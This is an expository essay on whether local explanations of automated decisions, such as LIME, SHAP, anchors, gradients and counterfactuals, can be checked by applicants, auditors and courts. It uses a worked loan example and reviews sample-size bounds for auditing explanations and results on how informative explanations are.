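# Whether local explanations can support verification and accountability of automated predictions

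## What a local explanation says and what it would mean to check it

Lenders, employers, universities and courts use machine-learning models, which learn from past cases to predict new ones, when they make decisions about individuals. Such a model may combine facts about a person in ways that nobody, including its builders, can follow step by step. A local explanation is an account of why the model gave its output for one case. The provider, the organisation that runs the model and issues its predictions, usually computes the explanation afterwards with a separate algorithm, then gives it to the affected person, the individual the prediction is about. Some laws require providers to do this. The hope is that people who learn the reasons for a decision can hold the provider to them. They can do so only if someone outside the provider can find out whether the explanation is true, and if a true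 explanation is enough to hold the provider to those reasons.

An applicant asks a bank for a loan, stating an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and four years in work. The bank refuses and explains in a letter that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £3,000 lower.

Suppose the bank's model adds up a score. Everyone starts with 30 points, gains one for each £1,000 of income, loses two for each £1,000 of debt and gains two for each year in work. The bank lends at 50 points or more. The applicant has 30 + 30 − 24 + 8 = 44 points, and a debt of £9,000 would have given her exactly 50. She knows none of this because she has only the letter. Real scoring models are rarely this simple. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider dozens or hundreds of inputs per person, and a complex model does not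 reduce to a sum, which is why methods for explaining single outputs exist.

### Five methods on one refusal

The bank's letter is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a case close to the real one for which the model gives the other answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the form with the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They also noted that one case has many counterfactuals. Our applicant would also have passed with an income of £36,000, or with seven years in work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, therefore distinguish a strong counterfactual, the nearest case with the other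 outcome, from a weak one, which is any case with the other outcome. The bank chose to mention only debt, but if £1,000 and one year count as equal distances, the nearest approved case has about £670 more income, £1,330 less debt and sixteen more months in work than hers.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single output by its gradient, the rate at which it changes when each input rises slightly from its present value. For the applicant, the gradient is plus one point per £1,000 of income, minus two per £1,000 of debt and plus two per year in work. The sign of each number shows the direction of that input's influence, and the size shows its strength. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it supports a conclusion about a £3,000 change only if the slope stays the same throughout.

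LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses inputs somewhat further from the applicant. The bank would generate thousands of variants of the applicant, run the model on each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the scores, counting closer variants more. The fitted function g minimizes the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the variants, where f is the model, z is a variant and π(z) is the weight given to that variant. A cap on the number of inputs in g keeps the result readable. For the bank's score, the fit recovers the weights one, minus two and two. Somebody has to choose how quickly π shrinks with distance from the applicant, which determines how large an area the fit describes.

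SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, assigns each input a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. Suppose the average applicant earns £36,000, owes £8,000 and has six years in work, which gives an average score of 62. Our applicant scores 18 points lower. When a model is a plain sum and the inputs are independent, each share is the input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value, so income accounts for minus 6, debt for minus 8 and years in work for minus 4. For other models, the bank would reveal the inputs one at a time, record how the expected score changes at each step, and average each input's changes over every possible order.

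Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division satisfies three reasonable conditions, among them that the shares add up to the actual score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem presupposes a rule for calculating the model's expected score while some inputs are hidden, so the division is unique only once that rule is fixed. The bank could fill in a hidden debt from applicants who resemble this one or from all applicants, and the choice may change the shares.

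An anchor is an if-then rule under which the output almost never changes. The applicant's anchor might be that anyone with an income of at most £32,000, debts of at least £12,000 and no more than five years in work is refused. Nobody who meets those conditions can score above 48. Without the condition on work, the rule would apply to more people, but some applicants with six or more years in work would pass. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define a rule's coverage as the share of cases to which it applies, and its precision as the share of those cases that it gets right. They required a precision of at least 95 per cent and, among rules that reached it, preferred those with wider coverage. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one of their anchors was a credit score of 649 or lower, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

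*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives several of these outputs a common form by defining a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule meant to match the model inside that region. An anchor states its region as ranges of income, debt and years. Gradients and LIME imply a region too, a small ball around the applicant, but the recipient does not learn how large it is. SHAP does not fit the definition, because it is unclear which region or simple rule its shares would stand for. This makes an anchor easier to check, since anyone who meets its conditions and gets a loan can be counted as an exception, while it is hard to say which other applicant's treatment would contradict "debt: minus 8".

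A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases. For the bank's sum, it would be the list of weights and the pass mark, which any applicant could use to work out her own result and everyone else's. Complicated models can rarely be described so briefly. Baehrens and colleagues show why, using a classic set of flower measurements and a model that separates one species of iris from two others. One of those two has smaller petals than the first species and the other has larger ones, so a single summary of how petal size affects the prediction would be wrong about one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Anchors* that simple models that imitate a complex one everywhere have a related defect, because users cannot tell where the imitation holds. Local explanations can be shorter because they do not claim to cover every case.

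### Genuine, faithful, right

An explanation is genuine if the provider computed it by the declared method, from the same model that made the decision. The explanation in the bank's letter would not be genuine if a clerk had picked "debt" from a list of stock reasons, or if the bank had run its explanation software on an older model.

An explanation is faithful if its claims match the model's actual behaviour in the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure unfaithfulness as the fraction of people in the region for whom the simple rule and the model give different answers. This fraction can be high even when the explanation is computed honestly. Suppose that, for someone with the applicant's income and years in work, the bank's model gives 44 points at any debt above £9,000 and 56 points at or below it. The bank runs LIME correctly and gets a fitted line that subtracts, say,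 one point per £1,000 of debt. The explanation is genuine, but an applicant who relies on it and pays off £2,000 will find her score unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced LIME that if a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful straight-line explanation. They suggested giving recipients an estimate of how well the line fits. The bank's counterfactual is still true of this model, so two genuine explanations of the same refusal can differ in faithfulness.

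Recipients can also apply a faithful explanation to inputs it doesn't cover. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME correctly showed that "not" had a positive influence on the prediction. A reader who assumed that "not" had the same influence in a sentence containing "not good" would have predicted the model's output wrongly.

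Whether the decision was right is a separate question. Suppose the letter is genuine and faithful, but the bank's file includes a £3,000 loan that the applicant paid off last year. Her true debt is £9,000 and her true score is 50, so the refusal is a mistake even though everything in the letter is correct about the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two standards for judging a decision. The first is what the person's true data warrant, given the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. The refusal fails this standard because it relied on the outdated loan record. The second is whether the person would actually repay, which is what the lender was trying to predict. A refusal can meet the first standard and fail the second, because an applicant whose accurate data indicate a high risk might still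 have repaid in full.

Both standards take the bank's own policy as given, and the policy may be unlawful. Suppose the pass mark is 50 for applicants born abroad and 44 for everybody else, and the applicant was born abroad. She would still have been approved with £3,000 less debt, but she would also have been approved with her debts unchanged had she been born in the country. The bank gave her only the first counterfactual, although the second is relevant to whether the policy is lawful.

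A sound decision can also come with a false explanation, as when a bank refuses someone for good reasons but sends her an invented one. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the practical example of a loan applicant who is told that her credit history is too short and her debt too high for her income. She has been given a reason for the refusal but has no way to find out whether the refusal was correct.

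### Who can check, and with what access

There would be little need to check an explanation if the parties wanted the same thing. A company that makes software for recognising skin cancer, for example, has good reason to give the doctors who use it helpful explanations. Bordt and colleagues contrast such cooperative settings with adversarial ones. Their standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan, where the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, and the bank knows this when it chooses what to send.

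The applicant has only one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) sets out what a person in that position can verify. She can check that the explanation concerns her own data, because it mentions debts of £12,000 and she knows what she declared. She can also check that it agrees with the outcome, since it gives a reason for refusal and the bank did refuse. She cannot check whether the stated reason leads to the stated result in any case but hers. A bank could therefore build a second model that looks respectable and gives the same result in her case, and explain that one instead. She could pay off £3,000 and apply again, but the bank may have changed its model by then, so a second refusal would prove little.

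A group of applicants, perhaps brought together by a consumer organisation, can pool their details, the decisions they received and the explanations they were given. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse this situation. The group can look for somebody with an income of £30,000, four years in work and debts of £9,000. If the bank refused that person too, and the model uses no other information, the letter was false. But finding such a person is difficult and can require more cases than a group could realistically collect.

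An auditor is a third party that checks the model or its explanations on behalf of others. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, but may be able to submit invented applicants instead of waiting for a suitable real one. One query with the debt set to £9,000 tests the bank's letter. Stewart would give the affected person the same power, as a right to submit altered inputs and observe the outcome without seeing inside the model. In both cases the bank runs the model out of sight, and a correct answer today does not establish that the same model made last month's decision. White-box access means seeing the model's parameters, and sometimes its code and training data. An auditor with all three can test whether the explanation is genuine by rerunning the explanation method and checking whether it produces the same letter, which queries alone do not allow.

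A court may start with less technical insight than any auditor, but it can order the bank to hand over documents and can appoint experts to read them. As Stewart observes, however, the rules that compel disclosure apply only after formal proceedings begin, and most people who dispute an automated decision never get that far.

### What accountability requires

A court also differs from the other parties in what it can do with an answer. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about European public institutions, but its definition carries over to a bank. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include bad publicity, or redress obtained by an ombudsman who has no power to punish. For Bovens,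 an actor that faces no possible consequences is merely giving out information. Openness is not enough either, because a bank can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing recommender systems, also treats accountability as a relationship, which needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. In the loan case the object is this refusal, the standard might be the law on discrimination or the bank's own lending rules, and the forum might be a regulator or a court.

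On this view, accountability for an automated decision is the provider's duty to answer for it to someone who can impose a consequence. The letter to the applicant is at most a first step, because she cannot penalise the bank herself. Unless she can take the letter to someone who can, the bank faces no consequence if the letter is false.

The duty to answer has little force if the forum cannot check the answers. If a bank tells a regulator that debt was the reason for a decision, and the regulator cannot check this, it can only decide whether to believe the bank. Asking more questions will produce more statements it cannot check. A bank with something to hide then has an incentive to send whichever explanation is hardest to object to, and an honest bank cannot show that its own explanation is any different. When the forum can check statements, anyone who makes a false one risks being caught.

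A forum can sometimes do without the provider's explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan recall how associations test nightclubs for discrimination by sending several people to the door who differ only in, say, skin colour, and comparing who gets in. The test does not use the bouncer's stated reasons. This method can expose a pattern, such as two pass marks, but a forum that wants to judge the reasons for a single refusal still has to rely on claims about that refusal and needs to be able to test them.

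A successful test does not settle the matter in the bank's favour either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard agreement between explanation and model as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider, because explanations that match the model closely can still mislead in other ways. In the example of the bank with two pass marks, an auditor who submitted the applicant's data with £3,000 less debt would get an approval, as promised in the letter, but would learn nothing about the rule that led to the applicant's rejection.

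## How many explained decisions outsiders would need to check the explanations

Applicants who pool their letters can test an explanation only on other people to whom it applies, so the number of letters they need depends on how common such people are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out this dependence in two theorems, one giving a number of cases that is always enough to judge a provider's explanations and the other giving a number that can be too few.

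### What the auditor estimates

Each explanation has a region R and a simple rule g. For the bank's anchor, R contains the applicants who meet its three conditions, and g is "refuse". The local loss measures unfaithfulness as the share of people in R for whom g and the model f disagree:

local loss = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R],

where x′ is a random member of the population. If a more complicated model than the bank's approved 4 out of every 100 applicants who met the anchor's conditions, the local loss would be 0.04. Only real people count, in their real proportions, so it does not matter if the rule fails for combinations of income and debt that no applicant has.

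To judge the provider, the auditor needs one figure for all its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg set a threshold γ and define the explainability loss as the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. With γ = 0.1, an explainability loss of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of applicants received a rule that is wrong for a tenth or more of the people it covers. They prefer this measure to the average local loss, which can be the same for a bank that gives a few people terrible explanations and one that gives many people mediocre ones.

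The last quantity is the locality, λ, the smallest share of the population that falls inside any region. If the bank's narrowest anchor covers one applicant in a hundred, λ is 0.01.

The auditor receives the data of n random people, with the model's output and the explanation for each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg sometimes call these cases queries, but their auditor cannot choose them. A consumer organisation that relies on the letters its members send in is in a similar or slightly worse position, since the people who send them in are unlikely to be a random sample.

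A sample is unlikely to give the exact share, so the definition of success allows two tolerances. The first, ε₁, lets the loss threshold γ shift up or down by that proportion, and the second, ε₂, allows an error in the estimated share. Suppose γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, and that 30 per cent of the bank's explanations have a local loss of at least 0.11 and 35 per cent have a loss of at least 0.09. Allowing an error of 10 percentage points either way, any estimate between 20 and 45 per cent counts as accurate. The auditor also accepts a small probability δ that the estimate falls outside this range.

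### A number of cases that is enough

An auditor can succeed with a simple procedure. The auditor splits the sample in two. For each person in the first part, the auditor finds everyone in the second part who falls inside that person's region and measures how often the rule disagrees with the model's output. If too few people fall inside, the auditor skips that explanation. The estimate is the share of the remaining explanations whose disagreement rate exceeds γ.

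The first part has to represent the provider's explanations as a whole, which takes on the order of 1/ε₂² people. The second part has to put enough people inside each region. Telling a disagreement rate just below the threshold from one just above it takes on the order of 1/(γ²ε₁²) people in the region. Since perhaps only a share λ of the sample lands there, the second part must be 1/λ times as large. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total is

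1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²).

With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is a million, and the first is negligible unless ε₂ is very small. Even if each of a bank's explanations is fairly broad, covering at least one applicant in a hundred, the auditor may need a million explanations.

The logarithmic factors are large here. With ε₂ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula in the proof gives about 108 million cases. Most of the excess comes from a cautious estimate of how many people fall in each region. A sharper standard estimate would reduce the total to between five and six million.

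The audit needs this many decisions largely because its tolerances are tight. With this procedure, telling a disagreement rate of 9 per cent from one of 11 per cent takes about 52,000 people in every region. An auditor who only needs to tell 5 per cent from 15 per cent can set ε₁ to 0.5, which divides the million decisions by 25, to 40,000. A national regulator could plausibly collect that many lending decisions, but a group of dissatisfied applicants probably could not.

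### A number that can be too few

The lower bound concerns explanations like anchors, whose regions are boxes (a range for each input) and whose rule is a single output. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. If the sample has fewer than about

c / (ε × λ^(1 − 8ε))

cases, where c is a constant, then for every auditing method there is a model, with explanations of locality λ, for which the method gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time. As the tolerances shrink, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound grows in proportion to 1/λ, as the upper bound does. With a tolerance of 0.01, explanations that are ten times narrower require about eight times as many cases.

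Even if nobody can judge a region without seeing other people in it, an auditor might be able to combine a little information about each of many regions into a statistic about all the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had to rule this out.

Suppose an explanation fails if it is wrong for more than 15 per cent of the people in the region it covers. At one bank, every explanation is wrong for 10 per cent of the people in its region, so none fails. At another, half the explanations are wrong for nobody and half are wrong for 20 per cent, so half fail. An auditor who checks one person from each region can expect the explanation to be wrong for 10 per cent of those people at both banks, however many regions there are. With two people from each region, the auditor can begin to tell the banks apart, because the explanation is wrong for both people in 1 per cent of regions at the first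 bank and 2 per cent at the second.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed two banks that are much harder to tell apart. With both tolerances at 0.01, exactly half the explanations fail at one bank and 13 in 24 fail at the other, but any given pattern of outcomes among fewer than 24 people from the same region has the same probability at both. The auditor therefore learns nothing about which bank it is auditing until it has sampled 24 people from one region, which takes an enormous sample when regions are small.

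The theorem has limits that matter for the loan example. It requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, and its proof assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂², so it applies only to explanations that cover fewer than about one person in 2,300. For regions that cover one person in a hundred, the theorems show that a few million cases are enough, but not that an auditor needs that many. The lower bound also describes a worst case, and real models may not resemble the constructed ones, but a distrustful auditor cannot assume that they don't.

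### Twenty features

How much the lower bound matters depends on how narrow explanations are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which accurate explanations must be extremely narrow. Each case has d features and lies on one of three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, with a third of the population on each. The model gives one output on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite output on the middle one. Each explanation consists of a ball around the case and a linear rule that draws one flat boundary between the two outputs. Gradients and LIME imply explanations of this form.

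For a case on the outer sphere, they proved that such an explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. A ball that covers more must include a wide, curved piece of at least one sphere. Every case on the middle sphere has two partners with the opposite output, one just outside the sphere and one just inside. Because the spheres are so close together, a flat boundary can classify both cases correctly in at most a third of the pairs. The rule is therefore wrong for at least a third of the cases in those pairs, which make up at least half the ball.

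With 10 features, an accurate explanation covers at most one person in about 20,000. With 20 features, it covers at most 3⁻¹⁹ of the population, or about 7 people in 8 billion, and a sample of a million people would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including anyone else covered by a given explanation.

The lower bound applies to explanations that give a constant output on a box, while the spheres example uses explanations that give a linear rule on a ball. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not prove a sample size for the spheres, so putting this λ into the lower bound does not establish that an auditor needs about a billion cases. The example does show that accurate linear explanations can be as narrow as the lower bound requires, even when the data and the model are easy to describe.

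The constants in the lower bound are also loose. For box explanations with λ = 3⁻¹⁹ and tolerances of 0.01, the explicit constant in the main proof guarantees only that about 84,000 cases can be too few. The theorem and one of the lemmas include an extra factor of 1/ε, which raises the figure to about 8.4 million. For explanations that cover one person in 10,000, with tolerances of 0.02, even the bound with the extra factor rules out only samples of up to 44 cases.

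Some of this slack comes from the counting rather than the construction. The constructed banks remain indistinguishable until 24 sampled people fall in one region. With regions as small as 3⁻¹⁹, a random sample of a billion people has a more than 99 per cent chance of leaving fewer than 24 in every region, so a billion cases can be too few to tell the banks apart.

That purpose, however, is to distinguish a provider with 50 per cent of its explanations above the threshold from one with 54 per cent. A provider that invents all its explanations is easier to detect. If regions of this size did not overlap, a million random people would include about 430 pairs who shared a region. If the bank had made up its rules without regard to the model, so that each was wrong for half the people it covered, about half of those pairs would contain a contradiction that the auditor would notice. This check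 becomes impractical as the number of features grows. If the regions shrank at the same rate up to 40 features, the auditor would need nearly three billion people to expect a single pair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's warning that users could not tell whether explanations were completely made up is therefore strongest for models with many inputs.

### Comparing people who received the same explanation

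An auditor could also ignore regions and compare people who received identical explanations. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz call an explainer consistent to the extent that such people also get the same output (*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, 2022). If the bank sends two applicants the same explanation and refuses only one, the explanation cannot fully account for the refusal. In a simple example from the paper, the model's output depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, and LIME produced the same weights for two cases with opposite outputs.

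Their second measure, sufficiency, covers everyone to whom an explanation applies, including people who received a different one. For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision, so it equals one minus the local loss.

The number of cases needed to estimate either measure depends on how many different explanations the provider uses. For each person in the sample, the estimator calculates the share of others with the same output among those who received the same explanation (or to whom it applies). If there are no such others, the person counts as zero. If a bank used 50 stock explanations equally often, 1,000 cases would be enough to estimate its consistency with a typical error of at most about 6 percentage points. If it had a million equally common explanations, hardly anyone in a sample of 1,000 would have a match, and the estimate would be close to zero regardless of the true value.

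Dasgupta and colleagues measured this effect on the Adult dataset, which has records of 48,842 people, including whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, as both the model and its explanation, so the true consistency was exactly 1. A few cases gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 end points, and therefore 64 possible explanations. For a tree with 2,048, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases.

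When every explanation is different, no sample is large enough to estimate consistency, meaning how often people given the same explanation also get the same output. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by comparing two explainers on an infinite population. One gives every person a unique explanation, so it is perfectly consistent. The other pairs people with opposite outputs and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is only one half. A finite random sample will almost certainly not include both members of any pair, so the two explainers look the same. In an experiment on film reviews, an explainer that highlighted every word was perfectly consistent by definition, but its estimated consistency was zero because no two reviews in the sample matched.

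A very specific explanation can be tested on few other people with either approach, but the number can differ greatly between the two. Dasgupta and colleagues generated an anchor for one man in the Adult data, a 38-year-old in farming or fishing whom the model placed in the lower income group. In the test set of about 16,000 people, 1,690 met the anchor's conditions, but only 53 received exactly the same anchor. An auditor who checks everyone who meets the conditions therefore has about 32 times as many cases as one who checks only people with the same anchor.

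### Explanations that ordinary samples can test

The farm worker's anchor also shows that explanations need not be narrow. It covered roughly a tenth of the test set, and the model gave 98 per cent of those people the same output. When Dasgupta and colleagues lowered the precision they required, the anchor covered 7,438 people, nearly half the test set, and 95 per cent of them got the same output. A consumer organisation with 7,000 random cases could expect about 700 of them to fall within the smaller region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be checked for tables with few columns. Their theorem also does not apply to some of these tables, because it needs at least one input that varies continuously so that regions can be made as small as the proof requires.

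They expect locality to be extremely small for images, which have thousands of pixels. An explanation usually highlights parts of one particular picture, so the rule it implies would be of little use for almost any other photograph. This is a plausible argument from published examples, but they did not measure the locality of any explainer in use. For a lender with a dozen inputs, locality could be anywhere between a tenth, as in the farm worker example, and a few people in the world, as in the spheres example.

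A single very narrow explanation is enough to make λ tiny, even if all the others are broad. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative measure, the size of the largest group in which nobody falls inside anybody else's region. The paper uses it to bound how many cases someone needs to estimate the average output in the region around each person, which for anchors amounts to estimating how often the rule fails. The required sample grows with two versions of this measure. The first is limited to groups to which the possible models can give every combination of outputs. The second is limited to groups in which everyone's region contains somebody with the opposite output, since a region where all outputs agree has no exceptions to count. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

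Bressan and colleagues also prove that if the largest such group has α members, the people whose regions cover a share λ or less of the population make up at most 2λα of it. If α is 50, for example, no more than 10 per cent of people can have explanations that cover one person in a thousand or fewer. An auditor could still judge the rest. When regions are small and mostly separate, α is large, and they regard their result as further evidence that such explanations are hard to audit. They leave open whether the same holds for linear rules.

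They also show that checking explanations can remain hard even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the share of exceptions in a region depends on how many people of each sort fall in it. An auditor who had the bank's formula would still need data about its applicants to know whether an explanation fails for 2 per cent of the people it covers or for 20.

These sample bounds do not cover SHAP because it does not specify a region. SHAP automatically passes the consistency test, since the shares always add up to the person's score minus a constant, and two people with the same shares must therefore have the same score. On the Adult data, however, 98 per cent of SHAP explanations were unique, and the estimated consistency was 0.02. When Dasgupta and colleagues cut each share to one decimal place, only 8 per cent were unique and the estimate rose to 0.95. This made the explanations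 comparable, but the test still checks only whether people with similar shares get the same output, not whether the bank divided the score correctly between income and debt.

The result of an audit may not hold for a different population either. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records at random into two populations, with about three quarters of the lower earners in the first and about three quarters of the higher earners in the second. Of four explanation methods, Anchors was the most consistent in the first population and SHAP in the second. A bank that passed an audit in one region might fail it in another with the same model and explanation software.

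### Submitting cases instead of collecting them

Most of the cost in these results comes from waiting for the right people to turn up. An auditor who may submit cases to the model can put every one of them inside the region of interest. Suppose the auditor submits n random, realistic cases from the region covered by the applicant's anchor and counts how often the model contradicts the rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability that the observed rate differs from the true one by t or more to

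2 × exp(−2nt²).

For an error of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, t is 0.05 and the probability must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), which is 737.8, so 738 answers are enough. This number does not depend on λ, the number of features in the model or the country's population, and it is the same for an anchor that covers a tenth of all applicants as for a region that covers seven people.

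An auditor who only wants to catch a badly wrong explanation needs far fewer cases. If the rule fails for 30 per cent of the people in the region, a random sample of ten of them will include at least one exception about 97 per cent of the time.

The auditor must first know the region in which the explanation holds. An anchor specifies this region, but LIME and gradients do not. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find one by querying the model. The method searches for the largest box centred on the person's data in which, with high probability, the explanation meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum level of agreement with the model. The auditor can then see how far the explanation applies even if the provider has not disclosed it.

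Realistic cases can be harder to obtain than answers. If the auditor makes up combinations of income, debt and years in work, the result shows how the model treats people who may not exist. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest drawing random cases from the population and discarding those outside the region, which they warn can take a long time. If the region covers one person in a hundred, the auditor would go through about 73,800 records to find 738. That may be feasible, because the records don't need to come with decisions or explanations. If the region covers 3⁻¹⁹ of the population, the search would take more than 800 billion draws, so the auditor would need a reliable way to generate realistic cases directly inside the region.

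The 738 answers also check only one explanation. To estimate what share of a bank's explanations is unfaithful, the auditor could test 738 randomly chosen explanations with 738 cases each, or about 545,000 queries in total. Some of the verdicts would still be wrong, particularly for explanations near the threshold. A computer can submit that many cases quickly if the provider cooperates, but a group of applicants has no way to submit them.

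The calculation shows how useful the right to ask questions is if the provider answers honestly. A provider that recognises an auditor's queries could instead answer them with a different model from the one it uses on applicants.

A provider can also pass all of these tests with useless explanations. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out, if the region contains only the person herself, a rule that repeats her result has a local loss of zero. The bank would be telling the applicant that it refuses everyone with exactly her income, debts and years in work. That statement is perfectly faithful, but she learns nothing from it about how the bank treats anyone else.

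## What a correctly computed explanation reveals about the model

An explanation can be uninformative even when the provider is honest. Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can conclude about a model's other outputs if the provider applies its declared method, without error, to the model that made the decision. For the methods in common use, she can often conclude nothing unless she already knows that the model is simple.

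### Which models remain possible

The applicant may know that the bank's model is a weighted sum or a decision tree, or only that it is some formula. F is the set of all models that fit what she knows. If the bank tells her that she scored 44, she can discard every model in F that would have given her a different score, which leaves a smaller set, F_predict. The explanation then lets her discard every model for which the same method would have produced a different explanation, leaving F_explain.

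Almost any explanation makes F_explain smaller than F_predict, so a smaller set alone does not show that an explanation is useful. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero for nearly everyone. An applicant with debts of £12,000 who learns that her gradient is zero can rule out trees with a cut at exactly that amount, but not trees with a cut a fraction of a penny higher, so she has learned nothing she can use.

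Günther and colleagues therefore look at other people's outputs. Draw a random sample S of n people from the population. Each model that is still possible gives them some pattern of scores. The explanation is informative if

Pr[some pattern of scores on S is possible under F_predict but not under F_explain] > 0.

If an explanation is uninformative, any scores that the people in the sample could have had before the applicant read it are still possible afterwards. An explanation that merely repeats her result is always uninformative. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, compared how well the two sets of models could fit random labels. The definition above comes from the revision of 30 November 2026 and is easier to satisfy, which makes the negative results stronger.

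### A straight line with a wiggle

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank's model is a weighted sum. The gradient gives her all the weights, and she can then use her own score to find the constant. F_explain therefore contains only one model, and she can work out everyone's score.

Now suppose she knows only that the model stays within a hundredth of a point of some weighted sum. The bank might have added this term to its score, where D is debt in thousands of pounds:

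0.01 × sin(300 × (D − 12)).

The term is zero for the applicant, so she still scores 44. It never changes anyone's score by more than a hundredth of a point, and it repeats about every £21 of debt. At exactly £12,000, however, it rises by three points per £1,000. The gradient for debt becomes −2 + 3 = +1, so according to a perfectly computed explanation, more debt would raise her score. That is true only for the next few pounds, and any increase large enough that she might care about it would lower her score.

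Adding different wiggles to the model could produce any other gradient. For any finite group of applicants, none of whom has exactly her data, a small region around her contains none of them. Changing the model only inside that region can produce whatever gradient the bank reported while everyone else's score stays the same. Günther and colleagues use this argument to prove that gradients are informative for weighted sums but completely uninformative for weighted sums with tiny wiggles, although no lender would notice the difference between the two.

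### Gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Gradients are informative if there are limits on both how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change. With a limit on steepness alone, the model can still change direction abruptly next to the applicant, so gradients remain uninformative. Gradients are also informative if the model is a polynomial whose degree and coefficients have known limits, but not if it could be any polynomial.

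SHAP depends on more of the model than a gradient does. Günther and colleagues study the version that fills in hidden inputs from all applicants. The shares it assigns to inputs depend on the average score and on the model's outputs for cases that match the applicant exactly in at least one input, such as a debt of £12,000. If every input varies continuously, a random sample contains no such cases. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny compartment with any score, leave the outputs that SHAP uses unchanged, and adjust one more compartment to restore the average. SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees. It is also uninformative for sums of deep trees that each use one input, even though it recovers each input's contribution to such a sum exactly. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth.

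The proof assumes continuous inputs. A lender that records time in work in whole years will have many applicants with exactly four years, and the proof does not cover them.

An anchor with a precision of 98 per cent describes a whole region of applicants, but the exceptions can be anywhere in that region. A deep enough tree can put a tiny compartment around each person in any finite group and make them all exceptions, as long as the compartments make up no more than 2 per cent of the region. Imperfect anchors are therefore uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, but a perfect anchor is informative for them because it allows no exceptions.

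The bank's letter is a weak counterfactual, so it establishes the outcome for only one other case. A deep tree or a continuous function could approve that case and refuse practically everyone near it, so the letter is uninformative for both kinds of model. Finding the smallest change to any single input would not help. The applicant could then rule out approvals only for people who differ from her in one input and match her exactly in the rest, and a random sample from a continuous population contains no such people.

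A strong counterfactual, the nearest approved case, is informative even for these complicated models. If £1,000 and one year each count as one unit of distance, the nearest approved case is two units from the applicant. The bank must therefore refuse everyone less than two units from her, including somebody with £1,500 less debt and the same income and years in work. Günther and colleagues note that practical software searches by rules of thumb and cannot guarantee to find the nearest case.

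Applicants who pool their letters face the same problem. Günther and colleagues prove that where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too, because the model's behaviour can change separately around each explained case. The group learns something from the decisions themselves, but the explanations add nothing certain about anyone else. Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one anchor for refusal is wrong for 10 per cent of its region, and a second, which covers exactly half of that region, is wrong for 20 per cent of that half. All of the first anchor's exceptions then fall within the second's region, so the bank refuses everyone in the other half.

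### Whether an attribution shows which way to move

An explanation can be informative without answering the applicant's question. For trees of limited depth, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on the average score, which the applicant can work out from her own score and her SHAP values. She can use that average to rule out some models, but she can't tell from it whether paying off debt would help.

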